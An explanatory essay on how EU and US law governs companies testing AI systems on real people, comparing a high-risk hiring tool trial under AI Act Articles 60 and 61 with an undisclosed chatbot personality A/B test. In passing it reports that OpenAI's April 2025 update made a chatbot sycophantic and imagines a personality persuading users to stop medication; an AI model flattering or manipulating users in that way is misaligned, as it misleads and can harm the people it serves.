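European Union law sometimes requires a company testing a new version of an AI system to inform its users, get their consent and let them leave the test. Whether it does depends mainly on what the system is for and hardly at all on how many people encounter it. A developer trying out a hiring tool on 1,800 job applicants needs a written plan, a regulator's approval and each applicant's consent, while a developer showing a chatbot's new personality to 12 million people may need none of these. American law does not regulate most company tests.

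### What counts as a real-world test

The main European law is the AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the full text.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market. The exemption covers replayed conversations, simulated users and clinicians rating answers, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts systems that researchers develop and use only for science. A university that altered a chatbot purely to study attachment would therefore be exempt from the Act, though its ethics board would still oversee the study.

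Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines a real-world test as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The trial must aim to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If the developer follows the rules for such tests, the trial does not count as putting the system on the market.

Those rules are mostly in Article 60, which applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on use. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and border control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, the original article covered only the uses in Annex III, and the 2026 amendment added products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A chatbot like AMIE could now come under Article 60 if it counted as a medical device, although its developer would still have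 to follow medical law on clinical studies.

### A hiring tool tried on real applicants

Suppose a software company has built a tool that ranks job applications, and a retailer agrees to try it. Annex III lists tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool counts as high-risk. The company can first test it on the retailer's old applications, because Article 2(8) exempts such tests. Before trying it on current applicants, the company must meet the conditions of Article 60.

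| Condition | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Plan | Set out the test's aims, methods, participants, location, duration and monitoring |
| Approval | Send the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, and wait for approval |
| Registration | Enter the test in an EU database and obtain an identification number |
| Agreement with the retailer | Explain the test and the tool, and agree who is responsible for what |
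| Time limit | Finish within six months, or give the authority reasons for up to six more |
| Vulnerable people | Protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability |
| Oversight | Have qualified people, with the training and authority they need, supervise the test |
| Reversible outputs | Make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the tool's rankings |
| Withdrawal | Let applicants leave at any time without giving a reason or losing anything by it, and delete their data on request |
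| Incidents | Report serious incidents, and fix the problem immediately or suspend the test |

The company is also liable for any damage the test causes, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. If another law requires an ethics review, the company still needs one.

If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. This weakens approval as a check, because an overworked authority could let a plan through without anyone reading it. The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that member states were late in setting up their authorities.

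Article 61 governs consent. Before the test, the company must tell each applicant, clearly and concisely:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause
- how the test will run and how long the applicant will be involved
- that they may refuse, or leave later, without explanation or disadvantage
- how to ask for the tool's ranking to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

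The company must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. Article 61 mentions inconvenience but not risk, which is an odd omission from a rule about consent. The Act's definition of informed consent partly makes up for this by requiring that people know about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision.

Article 60 waives consent only for law enforcement, when asking for it would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must not harm its subjects, and the testers must delete the subjects' data afterwards. A company that expects disclosure to spoil its results does not qualify for this exception.

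Applicants may not be able to consent freely to a test of the hiring tool. Someone who needs the job may agree because refusing could look uncooperative. The retailer could reduce this pressure by keeping the consent forms from its recruiters, so that they don't know who refused.

Reversing the tool's output is harder still. A recruiter can easily ignore a ranking, but once the retailer has hired somebody else, a wrongly rejected applicant can't have the job. In the safest design, recruiters decide without seeing the rankings and the company compares their decisions with the rankings afterwards, as the AMIE researchers did with the chatbot's treatment plans. However, this design can't show whether recruiters would trust the tool too much. To learn that, the company would have to show them the rankings and have somebody check every rejection before it goes out.

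The six-month limit also affects what the company can learn. Suppose the tool recommends interviews for 20% of men but only 15% of equally qualified women. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

A retailer with 300 applicants a month, half of them women, would reach 1,800 in exactly six months if everyone consented. If a third refused, it would need nine months and an extension. By then the tool would have rejected about 45 women who would have passed at the men's rate.

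Such a bias would probably count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The company would then have to report it and either fix the tool or stop the test. But the test would be almost over by the time the bias showed in the figures. The company could have found the same difference by ranking 1,800 old applications, without affecting anyone's chances of a job.

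### Cars, aircraft and machines

The 2026 amendments also created Article 60a, for AI in products such as cars, trains, aircraft and industrial machinery. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* shows that this provision doesn't permit any tests by itself. A member state that chooses to allow them must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The framework must require a testing plan that the developer and the authority agree on, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval.

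Most of Article 60's other conditions carry over, including consent, oversight, the time limit, withdrawal and incident reporting, but registration in the EU database and reversible outputs do not. The reversibility condition is probably omitted because some physical actions, such as a car braking, can't be undone. Its omission also removes a protection where mistakes can kill. Consent doesn't fully replace that protection, because the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test. A passenger in a self-driving car clearly participates, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it may not.

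### The rules on tests came first

Articles 60, 60a and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems on the market will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The delay perversely means that, for now, a careful trial with consenting applicants involves more duties under the AI Act than an untested launch. Until December 2027, the company could skip the test and sell its hiring tool without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under Article 111(2), it could generally continue to sell the same tool after that date, unless it changed the design significantly or intended the tool for public authorities. Laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply.

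Lawyers may dispute whether a company has to follow Article 60 yet. The EU has postponed the provision that classifies hiring tools as high-risk, but Article 60 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A cautious company will follow Article 60 anyway.

### A chatbot's new personality

Suppose the developer of a popular chatbot gives it a warmer personality for two weeks, but only for a random 1% of users. If the service has 1.2 billion users, as ChatGPT does, 12 million people worldwide get the new version. The developer doesn't tell them, and it compares their ratings and daily use with everyone else's.

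This test probably falls outside Article 60, because a general chatbot is not on the high-risk list. The Act classifies a system by the developer's intended purpose, so the chatbot doesn't count as a hiring tool just because some users ask it to compare CVs. It would count as one if the developer marketed it to employers for that purpose.

Article 60 also covers testing before a system goes on the market, and this chatbot has been on the market for years. The developer would call the new personality an update. The test might not meet the definition of a real-world test, because it is meant to find out whether people like the new version, not whether it complies with the Act.

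The exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does not cover real-world testing, so the Act's other rules can apply to such tests. But those rules do not require a developer to ask users before changing a general chatbot.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act could still matter. It bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A chatbot personality that persuaded users to stop taking their medicine might come close to breaking these rules. But a developer whose training accidentally produced flattery, as OpenAI's did in 2025, could argue that it had not used manipulation on purpose.

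Since the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office has been responsible for supervising most chatbots whose developers also built the underlying model. It can demand explanations, inspect premises and impose fines, but it has no rule about this kind of test to enforce.

### What data protection adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. It covers personal data, which here includes the users' conversations, their ratings and the record of which version each person received. The developer needs a legal basis for using these data. Consent is one, but many companies rely on "legitimate interests" instead. To do so, a company must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that users' interests don't outweigh its own.

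A developer can plausibly argue that improving its product meets this test. It must still tell people how it uses their data, and they can object. The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as what people write about their health. If the use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the developer must also assess the risks beforehand.

These duties protect users' privacy much better than their welfare. They limit what the developer may do with a conversation about a divorce, but hardly affect whether the chatbot gives good advice about it. Replaying old conversations raises more questions under the GDPR than running a live test in which the developer looks only at ratings, even though the live test is the one that could hurt somebody.

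### The Common Rule

In the United States, the main rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, require an ethics board to review a study and researchers to obtain informed consent. The board can waive consent if, among other things, the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. Many universities apply similar standards to all their research. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money. The company's test may also fall outside the rule's definition of research, which is a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot is making a business decision, even if it uses scientific methods.

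Academics at Cornell University took part in Facebook's experiment with users' moods, but Cornell decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal that published the study noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

One exception is the Food and Drug Administration's rules on consent and ethics review for trials of drugs and medical devices, which apply to companies regardless of who funds the trial. Maryland has also extended the federal protections to all research on human subjects in the state, though a company could still argue that a product test isn't research. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but usually only after they have occurred.

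The Common Rule did not require OpenAI to get anyone's permission before its A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025. Volunteers who used the standard ChatGPT in the MIT Media Lab's trial had more protection than members of the public who used an untested version.

### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

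The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the accord: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the companies wanted to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", which is close to a definition of alignment.

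The original text gave no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

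None of these commitments mentions tests on users, consent or ethics review. An auditor could examine how a company runs its A/B tests, and a board could ask about them, but neither has to. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks its commitments. Basu (2026) describes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as inviting the companies to police themselves.

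The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 9 September, policy advocates complained in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not published the framework. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell whether it dealt with tests on users.

### Should the law require more?

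The best argument for stricter duties is that only the hiring tool's test comes with a plan, consent and incident reports, even though the chatbot can also do serious harm and its test involves more than 6,000 times as many people. A written plan would also let an outsider see what a test leaves out, such as sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 test.

Such duties would not require anything unusual. The AMIE trial and the month-long trial of a relationship-seeking chatbot both had participants' consent, outside review and a way for people to stop, and both produced useful results.

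The first argument against requiring approval is the number of experiments. At the rate LinkedIn was running them, a regulator would receive about 20 plans every working day from that company alone, most of them probably for harmless changes such as moving a button. A 30-day wait for approval would more than double the length of a typical LinkedIn experiment. Delay can also hurt users. If OpenAI had needed approval to withdraw its flattering model in April 2025, people might have had it for another month.

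A more serious objection is that strict rules for tests encourage companies to release products untested, as they are already tempted to do with hiring tools. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same duties to a change whether the company tries it on 1% of users or releases it to everyone at once.

Extending Article 60 to every product test would therefore be a mistake, but a narrower duty could avoid these objections. Before a major change to how an assistant treats people, the developer would file a short plan listing the harms it will count and the results that would make it stop. It would not have to wait for approval, and urgent safety fixes would be exempt. The developer would also report serious incidents, tell users about the change and let them keep the old version for a while.

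Running two versions would still be expensive, and a plan does little good if nobody reads it. Lawmakers would also have to define a major change, and companies would have an incentive to call every change minor. They might do so honestly, since several small changes can add up to a major one, as they did in OpenAI's April 2025 update.
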